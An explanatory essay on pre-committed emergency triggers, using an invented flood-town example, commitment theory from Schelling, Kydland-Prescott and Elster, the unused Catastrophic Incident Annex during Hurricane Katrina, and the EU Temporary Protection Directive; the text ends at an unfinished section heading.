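# Pre-committed emergency triggers and whether they are used under pressure

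## What a pre-committed trigger is and why planners write one

A pre-committed trigger is a condition written down before an emergency, along with the action to take if the condition is met. Hospitals write triggers for calling in extra staff, and governments write them for evacuating a coast ahead of a hurricane. Some artificial intelligence developers have similarly promised to take specified precautions if their models show specified abilities. Activation means putting the prescribed measures into effect. Non-activation means that the condition is arguably met but nobody puts the measures into effect, as when US officials did not use their plan for catastrophes during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

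### The parts of a trigger

Suppose the council of a river town adopts a rule one dry summer. When the gauge on the old bridge reads 5.0 metres, the mayor orders the thousand people in the lower streets to leave, and they may return once the gauge has stayed below 4.5 metres for twelve hours. The rule has five parts. The indicator is what people watch, here the river level at the bridge. The threshold is the value at which action is due, here 5.0 metres. The mayor has the authority to act. The prescribed action is to evacuate the lower streets, and the condition for ending it is twelve hours below 4.5 metres.

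The council arrives at 5.0 metres by working backwards from the action. The lower streets flood at 6.0 metres, the fastest rise on record is 20 centimetres an hour, and the buses need five hours to move everyone. At that rate the water rises one metre in five hours, so the order has to go out at 5.0. If the mayor is likely to spend an hour consulting people first, the threshold has to drop to 4.8, and the town will have more false activations (evacuations with no flood). The Institute of Medicine's *Indicators and Triggers* (2013), a US advisory body's guidance for hospitals, ambulance services and health agencies, likewise recommends that planners settle the main responses first, then look for indicators, and then fix the trigger points and detailed tactics.

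The Institute of Medicine separates data that are certain, which staff can act on with little analysis, from data that are uncertain, which someone has to interpret. A gauge reading is close to certain. A forecast of tomorrow's peak is less certain but may give the town an extra day, so the council has to choose between time and certainty. A line painted on the bridge at 4.0 metres is a threshold, and it becomes part of a trigger only when someone attaches an action to it.

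The town's closing level is below its opening level, so the mayor does not have to send families home and out again while the river rises and falls around 5.0. Without an ending condition, an official who starts a costly measure must also decide when to stop it, with no agreed standard to cite. The Institute of Medicine therefore asks hospitals to plan indicators and triggers for returning to normal care as well as for leaving it.

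### Warnings, plans and stop buttons

A warning, such as a weather service announcement that the river will probably pass 5.0 metres tonight, gives people information but doesn't commit anyone to a response. It can still serve as the indicator in a trigger. In one of the Institute of Medicine's examples, emergency managers follow the watches and warnings of the US National Weather Service. The trigger point is a forecast that a Category 4 hurricane will make landfall in 96 hours, and the response includes evacuation orders.

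A general plan covers how to do something, and the trigger specifies when to start. The town's evacuation plan might list the bus routes, the shelters and the residents who cannot walk, but a mayor could follow it perfectly and still start six hours late.

An emergency stop control, such as the red button on a factory machine, lets a person halt something at once. No one has written down the condition for pressing it, so the timing depends on the judgement of whoever is nearby. A household circuit breaker, by contrast, cuts the power at a current its maker fixed in advance. The Institute of Medicine notes that a tripped breaker shows a building supervisor that there may be a problem, but not what it is. Similarly, a hospital that reports only that it has reached a trigger does not tell its neighbours what it needs.

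### Three ways to connect the threshold to the action

In the town's rule, "the mayor orders" could mean that she must give the order or that she decides whether to give it. Planners can remove this ambiguity in three ways.

Under a discretionary trigger, the measures begin only if a named person or body decides that they should. When the gauge reads 5.0, someone calls the mayor, and she decides whether to act. Under an automatic trigger, the measures begin without a further decision. At 5.0, the gauge sets off the sirens and the bus drivers report for duty. Under a default-to-act trigger, the measures begin unless someone shows in time that they should not. The town might send the buses unless its engineer shows, within thirty minutes of the 5.0 reading, that the river will peak below the streets.

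The difference is easiest to see when nobody acts. If the mayor is on a flight and the engineer has lost her phone signal, the town stays where it is under a discretionary trigger, but under either alternative it moves.

The Institute of Medicine draws a similar line between "scripted" triggers, which front-line staff can start as soon as they recognise the indicator, and "non-scripted" ones, which need expert analysis. Its example of a scripted trigger is a rule that an accident with more than 20 victims activates the mass-casualty plan. Staff still have to start the response, so a scripted trigger is not quite automatic, and the guidance has no category for a trigger that runs unless someone stops it. The Institute warns that a fixed response may commit too many or too few resources to an incident. It also expects small communities to be able to script more than large ones, because it is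 clearer there whether local resources will cope with a given event.

### The argument for deciding in advance

The case for writing a trigger rests on four premises:

1. People judge better in calm than in a crisis.
2. Pressure pushes them towards delay.
3. Planners can describe the relevant condition beforehand.
4. The decision they take in advance will still hold on the day.

None of these claims is obviously true, but if they all are, the town should settle the question in dry weather and leave as little as possible to decide at night while the water is rising.

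### Calm judgement and its limits

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, describes the traditional view of pre-commitment as a calm decision that forestalls heated ones. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea much of its modern form. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, discusses people who know they will later want something they now want to prevent. For example, a traveller who expects to stay up for the late film asks for a hotel room without a television. Schelling's harshest case is Captain Ahab in a film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns his stump closed, and he begs them to stop. Ahab understands the medical stakes at least as well as they do, but Schelling still expects his audience to side with the sailors. When the story resumes, Ahab bears them no grudge.

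Ahab is the exception, however. Schelling contrasts him with someone who books a winter ski holiday in summer and wants their winter preferences to govern. In most planning, as in the skier's, the later self is the better judge and the earlier self tries to serve it. A trigger therefore helps only if the mayor at 5.0 metres resembles Ahab more than the skier. The council did well to decide for her if she hesitates because shopkeepers are shouting at her. But if she hesitates because the operator of an upstream reservoir has just told her that its gates are closed, she knows something the council did not, and the rule will produce the worse decision.

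Schelling also questions whether the calm self is a fair judge. He sides with the self that sets the alarm clock against the self that wants to stay in bed, but notes that he writes only when awake, so the other self "goes unrepresented". Council members in August do not have to carry a sick parent down the stairs or close a shop in its best week, so some of what looks like better judgement may be distance from these hardships. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of the rule, as one might ask Ahab, helps only partly, because after a false activation many will say no even if the decision was right given what anyone knew at the time.

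### Whether pressure leads to delay

The second premise is false as a general statement about people under stress. Schelling's own list of ways people lose self-command includes drowsiness and procrastination, but also panic, anger and infatuation, which make people act too soon. A frightened mayor might evacuate the town at 3.5 metres. A threshold also restrains her, if everyone understands that the town should leave at 5.0 metres and not at lower readings.

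The narrower claim is that emergencies of this type favour delay because an evacuation tonight is certain to be expensive, while the flood is only possible. The next gauge reading will bring better information, so waiting one more hour seems to do little harm each time the question comes up. In the invented town, the buses move 200 people an hour. If the river keeps rising at its fastest recorded rate and the mayor waits one hour three times, she gives the order at 5.6 metres with two hours left. The buses take out 400 people, and 600 are still in the lower streets when the water arrives, even though each decision to wait may have been sensible. Evidence is needed to show how often officials behave this way, because the example is invented.

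### Plans that stop being optimal

Another argument for binding rules does not assume weakness or stress. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that policymakers who are well informed, far-sighted and agreed on their goals can still get a worse result by choosing the best action for the situation at each moment than by following a fixed rule. This happens because other people foresee the later choices and adjust to them beforehand.

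One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build there, but once houses stand, it is better to protect them. In a version with invented figures, a hundred families are considering building on the meadow below a town, and each values the site at $30,000 more than a plot on the hill. Without a levee, the expected flood damage would be $80,000 per house. A levee would prevent all the damage and cost national taxpayers $5 million.

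| Outcome | Value of sites | Levee | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No houses, no levee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Houses and a levee | +$3m | −$5m | 0 | −$2m |
| Houses, no levee | +$3m | 0 | −$8m | −$5m |

The best plan is to announce that there will be no levee. A family that believes the announcement compares a gain of $30,000 with a loss of $80,000 and stays on the hill. But if the houses go up anyway, refusing the levee leads to a total of −$5 million and building it to −$2 million, so a sensible government builds it. The families can work this out in advance, so they build the houses, the government protects them, and the country ends up $2 million worse off than if the announcement had been believable.

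Kydland and Prescott express the general point with calculus. Let S stand for social welfare, π₂ for the later policy, and x₁ and x₂ for what people do in the earlier and later periods, with X₁ and X₂ the functions that describe how those choices respond to policy and to earlier choices. A policymaker who decides on the day treats x₁ as past and leaves this term out of the calculation:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

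The factor in front of the bracket is how much the expected later policy changes earlier behaviour, which here means how much expecting a levee changes building. The bracket is how much that behaviour changes welfare, both directly and through what people do later. Deciding on the day gives the best result only if the factor or the bracket is zero.

A trigger is a rule that sets out in advance different responses to different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explanation of the theory by one of the regional US central banks, distinguishes this kind of rule from one that never varies, such as never providing flood relief.

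The argument applies to the evacuation only to the extent that people prepare according to what they expect the mayor to do. If the bus company expects her to hesitate, it sends its drivers home. An order then achieves less when the river reaches 5.0 metres, which makes it more reasonable for her to hesitate. A believable trigger keeps the drivers on call. The river rises at the same speed whatever anyone expects of the mayor, and Kydland and Prescott limit their result to situations in which the planner faces other decision-makers, not nature alone. Where nobody would prepare differently, their theory gives the town no reason to bind its mayor, and the case for a trigger has to rest on the advantage of deciding calmly rather than under pressure.

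The table also supports an objection to such rules, since the worst outcome occurs when nobody believes the rule and the government follows it anyway. A law against building on the meadow, which Kydland and Prescott mention as the missing safeguard, would be safer than a promise to be firm later, because with no houses there the government would have no reason to break such a promise.

### Describing the condition beforehand

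A trigger can bind only if people can agree that its condition holds. Schelling (1956) explains why in his discussion of threats in *An Essay on Bargaining*. If one side threatens to punish conduct that passes certain limits, and the limits are vague, both sides will have an interest in agreeing that the limits have not quite been passed, because punishment would hurt them both. Schelling concludes that the terms should leave as little room for judgement as possible, even if that makes them somewhat arbitrary. One of his examples is the agency that distributed Marshall Plan aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 it declared that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The declaration lacked credibility because the agency had fixed no base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything.

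A threat has failed if the person who made it must carry it out, whereas the town writes its trigger in order to use it. But in both cases people are tempted to decide that the line lies a little further on. The mayor, the shopkeepers and most residents would all be relieved to hear that "serious flooding" had not yet begun, and a trigger of 5.0 metres is harder for them to dispute than that phrase.

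Precise conditions fit some emergencies badly. The Institute of Medicine likes numerical "bright lines" because staff recognise them easily, and thinks they can work for something like a single case of anthrax. A cluster of diarrhoeal illness in a city is harder, because someone has to distinguish it from the usual variation. Even a rule to activate the disaster plan for any tornado would have been wasteful in Minneapolis in 2011, though right in Joplin, Missouri, where the same storm system produced a tornado that devastated the city. Responders in Joplin immediately and rightly adopted crisis measures. The Minneapolis tornado hit a neighbourhood, but no hospital or ambulance service activated its disaster plan, because early reports showed mostly minor injuries that normal operations could handle.

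Planners also cannot predict every disaster, as the Institute of Medicine accepts. A dam upstream might crack while the gauge still reads 3.0 metres, or a fallen tree might jam the gauge at 5.2 on a dry day. The bridge on the evacuation route might already be under water, so that following the rule would send the buses into the flood. The usual remedy is an exception for unusual circumstances, but most circumstances look unusual in a crisis, and Schelling warns that visible loopholes weaken a commitment. One compromise is a default-to-act trigger, under which the evacuation goes ahead unless the engineer gives her reasons for stopping it before the deadline.

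Schelling suggests another approach. He advises against staking everything on one critical point and prefers, where possible, a series of small steps with a small response to each. The town could put its staff on call at 4.0 metres, move the nursing home at 4.5 and clear the streets at 5.0. A mistake at 4.0 does little harm, and each step that officials take on time makes the next one more believable. This works for rivers that rise slowly but helps little when a dam breaks.

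### Whether the earlier decision holds

Even a precise condition does not ensure that the town will keep its word. Schelling lists several ways to strengthen a commitment. A negotiator can pledge his reputation in public, act under instructions that he has no power to change, or make a bet with a third party that he will lose if he gives way. Schelling notes that the bet is weak because the other side can pay the third party to release him. A council that can cancel its evacuation rule with one telephone call has made a similarly weak commitment. Reinterpreting the rule is even easier. Schelling observes that someone who wants to retreat looks for a reading of the original commitment under which he is not retreating. A mayor, for example, might claim that the rule's 5.0-metre threshold applies only to a sustained water level.

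Kydland and Prescott propose simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. For instance, they suggest that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. They add that the rules could be hard to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception is sensible for monetary policy, but it would undo the commitment in an emergency trigger, because emergencies are when the trigger is meant to apply.

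The standard image of a commitment that holds is Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. The political theorist Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding on the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, people bind themselves when they make one decision now in order to make another more likely later, by setting up some process in the outside world, so a firm resolution to be strong does not count. He also suggested that societies bind themselves through some democratic institutions, such as periodic elections.

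Elster later withdrew much of that suggestion. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and notes that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears.

Elster's article *Ulises revisitado* gives two reasons to doubt that a society can bind itself as a person can. The first is that a constitutional limit may bind people other than those who wrote it. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from stationing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in making that rule, so the assembly bound him. Likewise, a majority of 51 per cent that expects to become a minority can write its preference into a constitution and require 67 per cent to remove it.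 The second reason is that a society usually has no outside enforcer. A person can hand his money to a bank that will refuse to return it for a year, but a society has nothing comparable apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. When India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution.

The invented council is in much the same position as the French assembly. It binds the mayor and the residents of the lower streets, who may have voted against the rule and who will lose the most working days to false activations. The Ulysses story therefore cannot justify the trigger by itself, because not everyone the trigger binds asked to be bound. Elster still finds the idea of pre-commitment useful for asking whether an arrangement has good restraining effects, whoever set it up and for whatever motive.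 He also accepts that a few political bodies have knowingly bound themselves, and cites the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which created a constitutional court with power to overturn parliament's laws.

His point about enforcement applies most strongly to national governments, which have little authority above them. A town can use an outside party, either by asking the regional government to issue the order at 5.0 metres or by signing a contract under which the bus company sends its drivers when the gauge reaches that level and is paid even if the mayor has changed her mind.

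## The unused catastrophe plan in Hurricane Katrina

In August 2005 the US government had a written plan for sending help to a catastrophe without waiting for a request. Only Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, or someone he designated could activate it. Hurricane Katrina then flooded most of New Orleans, killed 1,326 people and displaced more than 700,000, according to *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006), by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General. Chertoff later called the storm an "ultra catastrophe", but he never activated the plan. The inspector general and two committees of Congress investigated, and their reports make this the clearest documented case of a discretionary trigger that nobody used.

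### From requested to unrequested aid

American disaster relief normally begins when a governor asks the President to declare a disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal relief law, and describes how it has overwhelmed the state. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has traditionally expected further requests for each kind of help, such as drinking water or search teams. Officials call this a "pull" system. The Senate investigators' chapter on the *Department of Homeland Security* defends it for ordinary disasters, because states have the power to order evacuations and commandeer resources, and local officials know the area and answer to its voters. The system fails when a disaster leaves officials unable to make the requests.

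The National Response Plan, a federal framework of more than 400 pages, had a six-page section for catastrophes. This section, the Department of Homeland Security's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2004), defines a catastrophic incident as one that causes "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". Once the Secretary recognises such an incident, he is to begin carrying out the annex immediately. Federal agencies then send preselected packages of medical teams, rescue teams and supplies towards the area, in what officials call a "push". They send each listed resource unless someone can credibly show that the area does not need it.

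The Annex's default to act therefore depended on a discretionary decision. Once the Secretary gave the order, the trucks would move unless somebody objected, but without it nobody was instructed to send them. The drafters foresaw that a clear picture of the damage might take 24 to 48 hours or longer, and they wanted the response to begin without one. However, they did not say who had to ask the Secretary for a decision or set a deadline for making it. They also set no numerical threshold for "extraordinary", although their planning assumptions mention casualties and displaced people "possibly in the tens of thousands". Katrina displaced so many people that the lack of a threshold can explain little of what happened after landfall.

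### The days around landfall

By the evening of Friday 26 August, the National Hurricane Center expected Katrina to strike southeast Louisiana and New Orleans as a Category 4 storm. Engineers had designed the city's levees for roughly a Category 3. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House select committee's report on Katrina, describes a FEMA exercise, Hurricane Pam, which had predicted that such a storm would put three-quarters of the city under water and kill 60,000 people. President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana on Saturday 27 August. The Annex covers action "in anticipation of" a catastrophe as well as after one, so Chertoff could have activated it that day.

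Katrina made landfall on the morning of Monday 29 August. That evening Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA public affairs officer, saw from a Coast Guard helicopter that about 80 per cent of New Orleans was under water and telephoned FEMA's director, Michael Brown. A written report of what he had seen reached the White House shortly after midnight. Officials there did not treat the levee breaches as confirmed until about 6:30 on Tuesday morning.

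On Tuesday 30 August, Chertoff signed a memorandum declaring Katrina an "Incident of National Significance", the plan's label for events that need a coordinated national response. He told reporters the next day that it was the first such declaration. In *Failures in National Response Plan*, a chapter of its 2006 report on Katrina, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs found the declaration superfluous, because under the plan every emergency that the President declared automatically became such an incident. Katrina had been one since Saturday, and the Inspector General counted 19 other disasters with the same status since April.

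Chertoff testified that he knew the declaration was unnecessary and wanted to document his steps before a cabinet meeting. But Robert Stephan, who had led the drafting of the plan, told Senate investigators that someone in Chertoff's office had added the declaration to a text Stephan's staff had written. He "got the sense" the office did not know it was a mistake until he pointed it out. The investigators also read the plan differently. The House committee criticised Chertoff for not designating an Incident of National Significance by Saturday, but under the Senate's reading, the President's declaration had already created one.

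### The claim that the Annex was for surprises

The department's main defence was that the Annex did not apply. In October 2005 its spokesman, Russ Knocke, told the magazine Government Executive that the Annex was for "no-notice" incidents, in which there is no warning or time to send supplies ahead (*DHS failed to use catastrophe response plan in Katrina's wake*). Forecasters had tracked Katrina for days, and Brown was in the region before it struck.

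The Annex does not contain that limit. Its nearest passage is a planning assumption that a catastrophic incident "may occur with little or no warning", which does not rule out incidents that come with warning. The defence has more support in the Supplement, a longer operational document that DHS had drafted but not yet issued. The draft applied to "no-notice" or "short-notice" events and defined neither term. The Senate committee thought that a massive hurricane two or three days from a major city could count as short notice, and pointed out that the draft's deployment schedule mentioned hurricanes. Federal officials replied that Katrina had given too much notice to count even as a short-notice event. The department was not alone in its reading, since the Inspector General also described the Annex as covering no-notice and short-notice incidents.

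The argument is weaker as policy than as interpretation. Advance notice is a reason to rely on requests only if the state can use the time to work out what it needs and can still ask for more after the disaster. The forecast gave Louisiana two days' notice, but the storm then destroyed the state's communications. David Walker, who headed Congress's audit agency, told senators that it "just defies common sense" to be less proactive about a known disaster than about a surprise.

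There is also no sign that, when the decision was due, anyone ruled out the Annex because the storm had been forecast. Neither John Wood, Chertoff's chief of staff, nor David Garratt, the FEMA official who had led the work on the Supplement, knew of any discussion of the Annex in the days before landfall. The defence looks more like the retreat by reinterpretation that Schelling describes, although the Senate committee could not establish whether department leaders had privately considered activating the Annex.

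### Deference to the states

The no-notice claim was based on respect for state authority, which was a serious concern. Brown told Congress that he had tried to persuade Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, to "federalize" the response and that she had refused. The National Governors Association strongly opposed federal control of disaster response, as Government Executive reported in the same October article, and Florida's governor, Jeb Bush, predicted that federal control would be a disaster as bad as Katrina.

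Activating the Annex, however, was a much smaller step and created no new legal powers. Under the Annex, federal agencies were to notify and coordinate with the states as long as this did not delay deployment. Supplies generally stayed at federal staging areas until state or local commanders asked for them, and states paid no share of the cost of sending them there unrequested, so a governor had little to lose.

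After Hurricane Iniki hit Hawaii in 1992, FEMA sent supplies to the island of Kauai before local officials requested them. The House committee cites a 1993 audit that found this more effective than the slow delivery of help to Florida after Hurricane Andrew, also in 1992. In Katrina, federal officials said they were respecting the state, but Colonel Jeff Smith, deputy director of Louisiana's emergency preparedness office, called the decision not to implement the Annex part of the biggest single failure of the federal response. The committee acknowledges that Louisiana had earlier said it was satisfied with the supplies FEMA had placed nearby, so federal officials may have had little warning that the state wanted more.

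The rule about staging areas was a weakness in the Annex. Activation would have brought help closer to New Orleans, but if local commanders could not ask for supplies, the trucks might have stopped a few hours short of the people who needed them. The Annex allowed officials to suspend the request procedure "under extreme circumstances", but someone would still have had to decide that those circumstances existed.

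### The unissued Supplement

The core of the Supplement was an hour-by-hour schedule of the resources each agency would deploy automatically once the Secretary gave the order. Garratt told the Senate committee that his group had finished 99 per cent of the Supplement by late 2004, and that every agency concerned approved it except the Defense Department. The department objected to the terms for reimbursing certain costs of care in a related agreement on a national network of emergency medical teams. The agencies signed that agreement around 6 September 2005, eight days after landfall and apparently only after White House staff intervened.

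The Inspector General says the Supplement was approved in September 2005, but according to the Senate report, DHS never issued it. An official told Senate staff in December that the department had put the document on hold while it revised the wider plan, so both accounts may be right.

A dispute over medical bills thus left the Annex without most of its operational detail, and an official might reasonably have wondered what activating it would do. But people could still use the Annex without the missing schedule. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services cited it when they asked the Pentagon for help and began moving medical resources towards the Gulf Coast, even though Chertoff had not activated it. Chuck Mills, a veteran incident commander, told Senate staff that "only a lawyer" would fail to see that it was useful for creating a sense of urgency. When the Department of Homeland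 Security defended itself publicly in October, it said that the Annex did not apply, not that it was incomplete.

### One exercise, and nobody to raise the question

When DHS released the National Response Plan in January 2005, Chertoff's predecessor, Tom Ridge, promised that it would "bring definite results now". The office responsible for teaching the plan to federal, state and local staff had fewer than ten people and relied largely on online courses, with sessions as short as 15 minutes. The department held one large exercise before Katrina, in April 2005, when officials from 27 federal departments and dozens of state and local agencies responded to a simulated plague outbreak in New Jersey and a simulated chemical and explosives attack in Connecticut. The department's inspector general concluded that participants at every level of government fundamentally misunderstood the plan.

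An exercise built around terrorism also gave officials no practice in recognising a hurricane as a reason to activate the Annex. The House committee found that no one had ever properly exercised the Annex. Most disasters are not catastrophes, so federal staff had spent their careers responding to requests for help. Without a clear order to change, they worried that sending unrequested help would waste money or take resources from elsewhere. Their superiors also had reasons to fear a serious mistake.

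Unfamiliarity with the Annex best explains why the staff around Chertoff recalled no discussion of it. On 27 August, two days before landfall, Garratt wrote to Janet Benini, a former White House official who had worked on the Supplement with him, that he had heard no talk of activating it. Both knew the document well enough to notice that no one was discussing it, but neither had a formal way under the Annex to force a decision. After the storm, the Inspector General could not find anyone who could say definitively whether the department had activated the Annex.

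The plan provided for a group that might have raised the question, the Interagency Incident Management Group, which brought together senior officials from the main federal agencies to anticipate needs and recommend action to the Secretary. But Chertoff also had to decide when to convene it, so the advice that could have prompted him to use one discretionary trigger depended on his using another. On the weekend before landfall, White House officials pressed his department to convene the group. He did so roughly 36 hours after the storm struck.

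### Whether activation would have changed the response

Chertoff later argued that the omission made no difference. In written answers to senators, he said that before landfall FEMA had deployed "100% of the assets" that the Supplement called for in the first 48 hours. The department supplied a supporting table, and the Senate committee's staff checked its entries. The table recorded that officials had convened the interagency group and named a lead federal official on time, although both steps came the day after landfall. It listed 18 disaster medical teams as in the area by 25 August, but on the night of 28 August FEMA had only four full teams and two partial ones in position, all but one outside Louisiana and Mississippi. The table counted ice, water and tents as ready because they were in the warehouses where FEMA always keeps them.

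The Inspector General gives the department more credit than the Senate does, finding that every FEMA team listed in the Supplement had begun to deploy before landfall and that FEMA had usually sent more teams than the list required. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a team that has begun to deploy may not have arrived. The Inspector General's finding also covers only FEMA's teams. The draft Supplement listed 131 actions for the first 96 hours, and DHS led or supported 79 of them, so other agencies would have had to carry out the remaining 52.

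The House committee adds that after supplies are placed near a disaster, someone still has to send them in. In Katrina, individual officials made that decision over several days. Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, bought water and ice for Mississippi's coastal counties and emailed William Carwile, the federal coordinator there, that he was not sure he had an official mission. Carwile told him to continue and promised to sort out the paperwork later. In Louisiana, FEMA staff flew food and water to stranded people and hired more than 100 ambulances without a state request. In other cases they did not act on requests that state and local officials made during conference calls, because they expected written versions to follow. These inconsistent responses are the best evidence that failing to activate the plan did harm, because a single order on Saturday or Monday could have made it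 clear to everyone that they no longer needed to wait for the forms.

The evidence that the order would have rescued people sooner is weaker. The federal government first decided to obtain buses for New Orleans on Tuesday, when a FEMA official at the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter, saw the water approaching. Large numbers of buses arrived on Thursday. The Senate committee doubted that even a finished Supplement would have been adequate, because the schedule only prioritized resources already in the plan. Garratt himself called it "basically just an acceleration model". The committee wanted much more detailed planning for particular catastrophes.

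The committees agree that Chertoff should have activated the Annex but differ on how much it would have helped. The House committee wrote that the Annex was "specifically written for a disaster such as Katrina" and partly blamed his failure to use it for the late arrival of boats and buses. It quoted Smith's view that activation would have brought troops and supplies days earlier. The Senate committee said only that the Annex "might have alleviated difficulties", and it put much of the blame on an incomplete and largely untested plan. The Senate committee's more cautious view fits the evidence better. Smith had reason to emphasise federal failings, since the Senate report blamed Louisiana's own lack of capacity for much of the confusion over command. James Loy, a former deputy secretary of DHS, told Government Executive that the Annex could have saved lives and that poor execution was more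 to blame than the plan, but he had helped to write the plan.

### What replaced the Annex

DHS broadened the Annex's scope in May 2006 with the *National Response Plan Notice of Change*. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that the revision gave officials more flexibility to deploy resources in advance. The shorter National Response Framework replaced the whole plan in March 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Response Framework* (2011). The old Annex remained in effect until that November, when DHS's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) replaced it.

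The 2008 version of the Annex partly adopts the defence that the department had offered after Katrina. It describes the Annex as "primarily designed" for no-notice or short-notice incidents, and it assumes that a catastrophe "will" occur with little or no warning, where the 2004 version said "may". It also explicitly lets agencies deploy "appropriately tailored" resources ahead of a forecast catastrophe such as a major hurricane. The rule that every listed resource goes unless someone shows that it is not needed had covered all catastrophic incidents, but the 2008 version limits it to those with little or no notice. If officials recognise only during the response that an incident is catastrophic, they are to start whatever listed actions remain. For a storm like Katrina, the new Annex removes the doubt about whether it applies but gives officials more choice about what to send, and the Secretary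 still decides whether to begin.

FEMA's *Incident Annexes* page still listed the 2008 version as current in June 2012. A later federal law, *6 U.S.C. § 824*, requires the Secretary to add a catastrophic incident annex to each federal interagency operational plan. It is unclear whether any Secretary has activated the 2008 Annex. Hurricanes Gustav and Ike, two early tests of the Framework, struck in September 2008, before the new Annex existed. According to the Congressional Research Service, some officials said in the following years that recent disasters had needed too little federal help to show how well the Framework worked.

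## Thresholds too vague to compel a decision

The Catastrophic Incident Annex set no numerical threshold, but this mattered little after Katrina struck because the damage was obvious and one official could decide alone. Vague wording matters more when a group must first agree that the condition holds. European Union governments can protect a whole population of refugees at once if there is a "mass influx", and the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Neither phrase has a numerical threshold, and officials in both systems have held back while others thought the condition was plainly met.

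### The definition of a mass influx

EU countries normally examine asylum claims one at a time, and the process can stall when hundreds of thousands of people arrive together. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/55/EC* (2001), usually called the Temporary Protection Directive, lets countries skip that examination for a named group. Everyone in the group gets a residence permit, permission to work, medical care, schooling for children and help with housing. The protection lasts a year and can continue automatically for a second, after which the Council can vote to extend it.

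The Directive defines a mass influx as the arrival of "a large number of displaced persons" from a specific country or region, and protection can begin when such an influx is only imminent. Protection is meant for such cases "in particular if" asylum systems may be unable to cope, which suggests that an overloaded system strengthens the case for protection but is not required. Beirens, Maas and colleagues (2016) evaluated the law for the European Commission in *Study on the Temporary Protection Directive* and found that the people involved could disagree on whether asylum systems must be overloaded, how many people make a large number, and how many member states must be affected.

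The European Commission deliberately set no numerical threshold for a mass influx in its *Proposal for a Council Directive on minimum standards for giving temporary protection* (2000). The arrivals must be substantial in number and share an origin, and a gradual flow does not count unless it grows until the normal system cannot absorb it. The Commission thought a mass influx was otherwise "impossible to quantify in advance", so governments would have to make a joint decision instead of relying on a figure. There was already some reason to doubt that they would. They had adopted two burden-sharing instruments in 1995 and 1996, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia, and had used neither, even when refugees fled Kosovo in 1999.

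Activation takes two steps. First, the Commission, the EU's executive, must make a proposal. A member state can ask for one, and the Commission must examine the request, but it has no deadline for answering. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then votes by qualified majority, which currently means at least 55 per cent of the states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A yes vote binds all the participating states.

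The Council must base its decision on the scale of the movement and on whether temporary protection is advisable, given what emergency aid on the ground could achieve. Whether it finds that a mass influx exists therefore depends partly on whether ministers want the consequences of that finding.

### Two refusals and one activation

In 2011, after uprisings in Tunisia and Libya, Italy and Malta asked the Commission to activate the Directive. MaltaToday's *Malmström waits for ‘a Kosovo in the Med’ to activate Solidarity Mechanism* reported the response of Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner responsible, when she was asked about it before a ministers' meeting that April. "We cannot discuss numbers," she said, but the Directive was created after Kosovo and "We're not there yet." Italy's minister, Roberto Maroni, complained after the meeting that the other states had not met his requests, according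 to Agence Europe's *Italy again disappointed by partners' response* (2011). The Commission never proposed activation, so ministers had nothing to vote on and their refusal was informal, although some accounts say that the Council rejected activation.

The Commission came closer to discussing numbers in January 2015, when it was asked why it had not used the Directive for people fleeing Syria's civil war. It answered that almost 100,000 Syrians had applied for asylum in the first ten months of 2014, and that this scale, and the way member states were handling the applications, did not justify a proposal. Burbano-Herrera (2016), in *Why has the EU’s Temporary Protection Directive not been applied*, quotes the answer and notes how poor it looks in hindsight. More than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe in 2015. The EU agreed to move 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece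 to other member states, but by March 2016 it had moved 629.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days later, EU ministers broadly supported using the Directive, and on 4 March the Council activated it unanimously. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision establishing the existence of a mass influx* (2022) cites more than 650,000 arrivals by 1 March and a forecast of 2.5 million to 6.5 million. Two years earlier, the Commission had proposed repealing the Directive because it no longer suited member states' circumstances.

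| Episode | Arrivals | Average per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampedusa, Italy, 29 January to 21 September 2011 | 55,298 | about 230 | No Commission proposal |
| Mediterranean crossings, October 2015 (peak month) | about 221,000 | about 7,100 | No Commission proposal |
| From Ukraine, 24 February to 1 March 2022 | more than 650,000 | about 108,000 | Activated on 4 March |

Average daily arrivals differed enormously across the three episodes. A threshold of 50,000 arrivals a day would have separated Ukraine from both earlier cases, so the EU could have defended its choices on numbers alone. A threshold of 5,000 a day would have required activation in October 2015. Neither figure is obviously wrong, and nobody had agreed on a threshold. Beirens and colleagues found no clear-cut case for activation between 2001 and 2014 but concluded that some member states "certainly experienced" a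 mass influx in 2015.

### Why the same words worked in 2022

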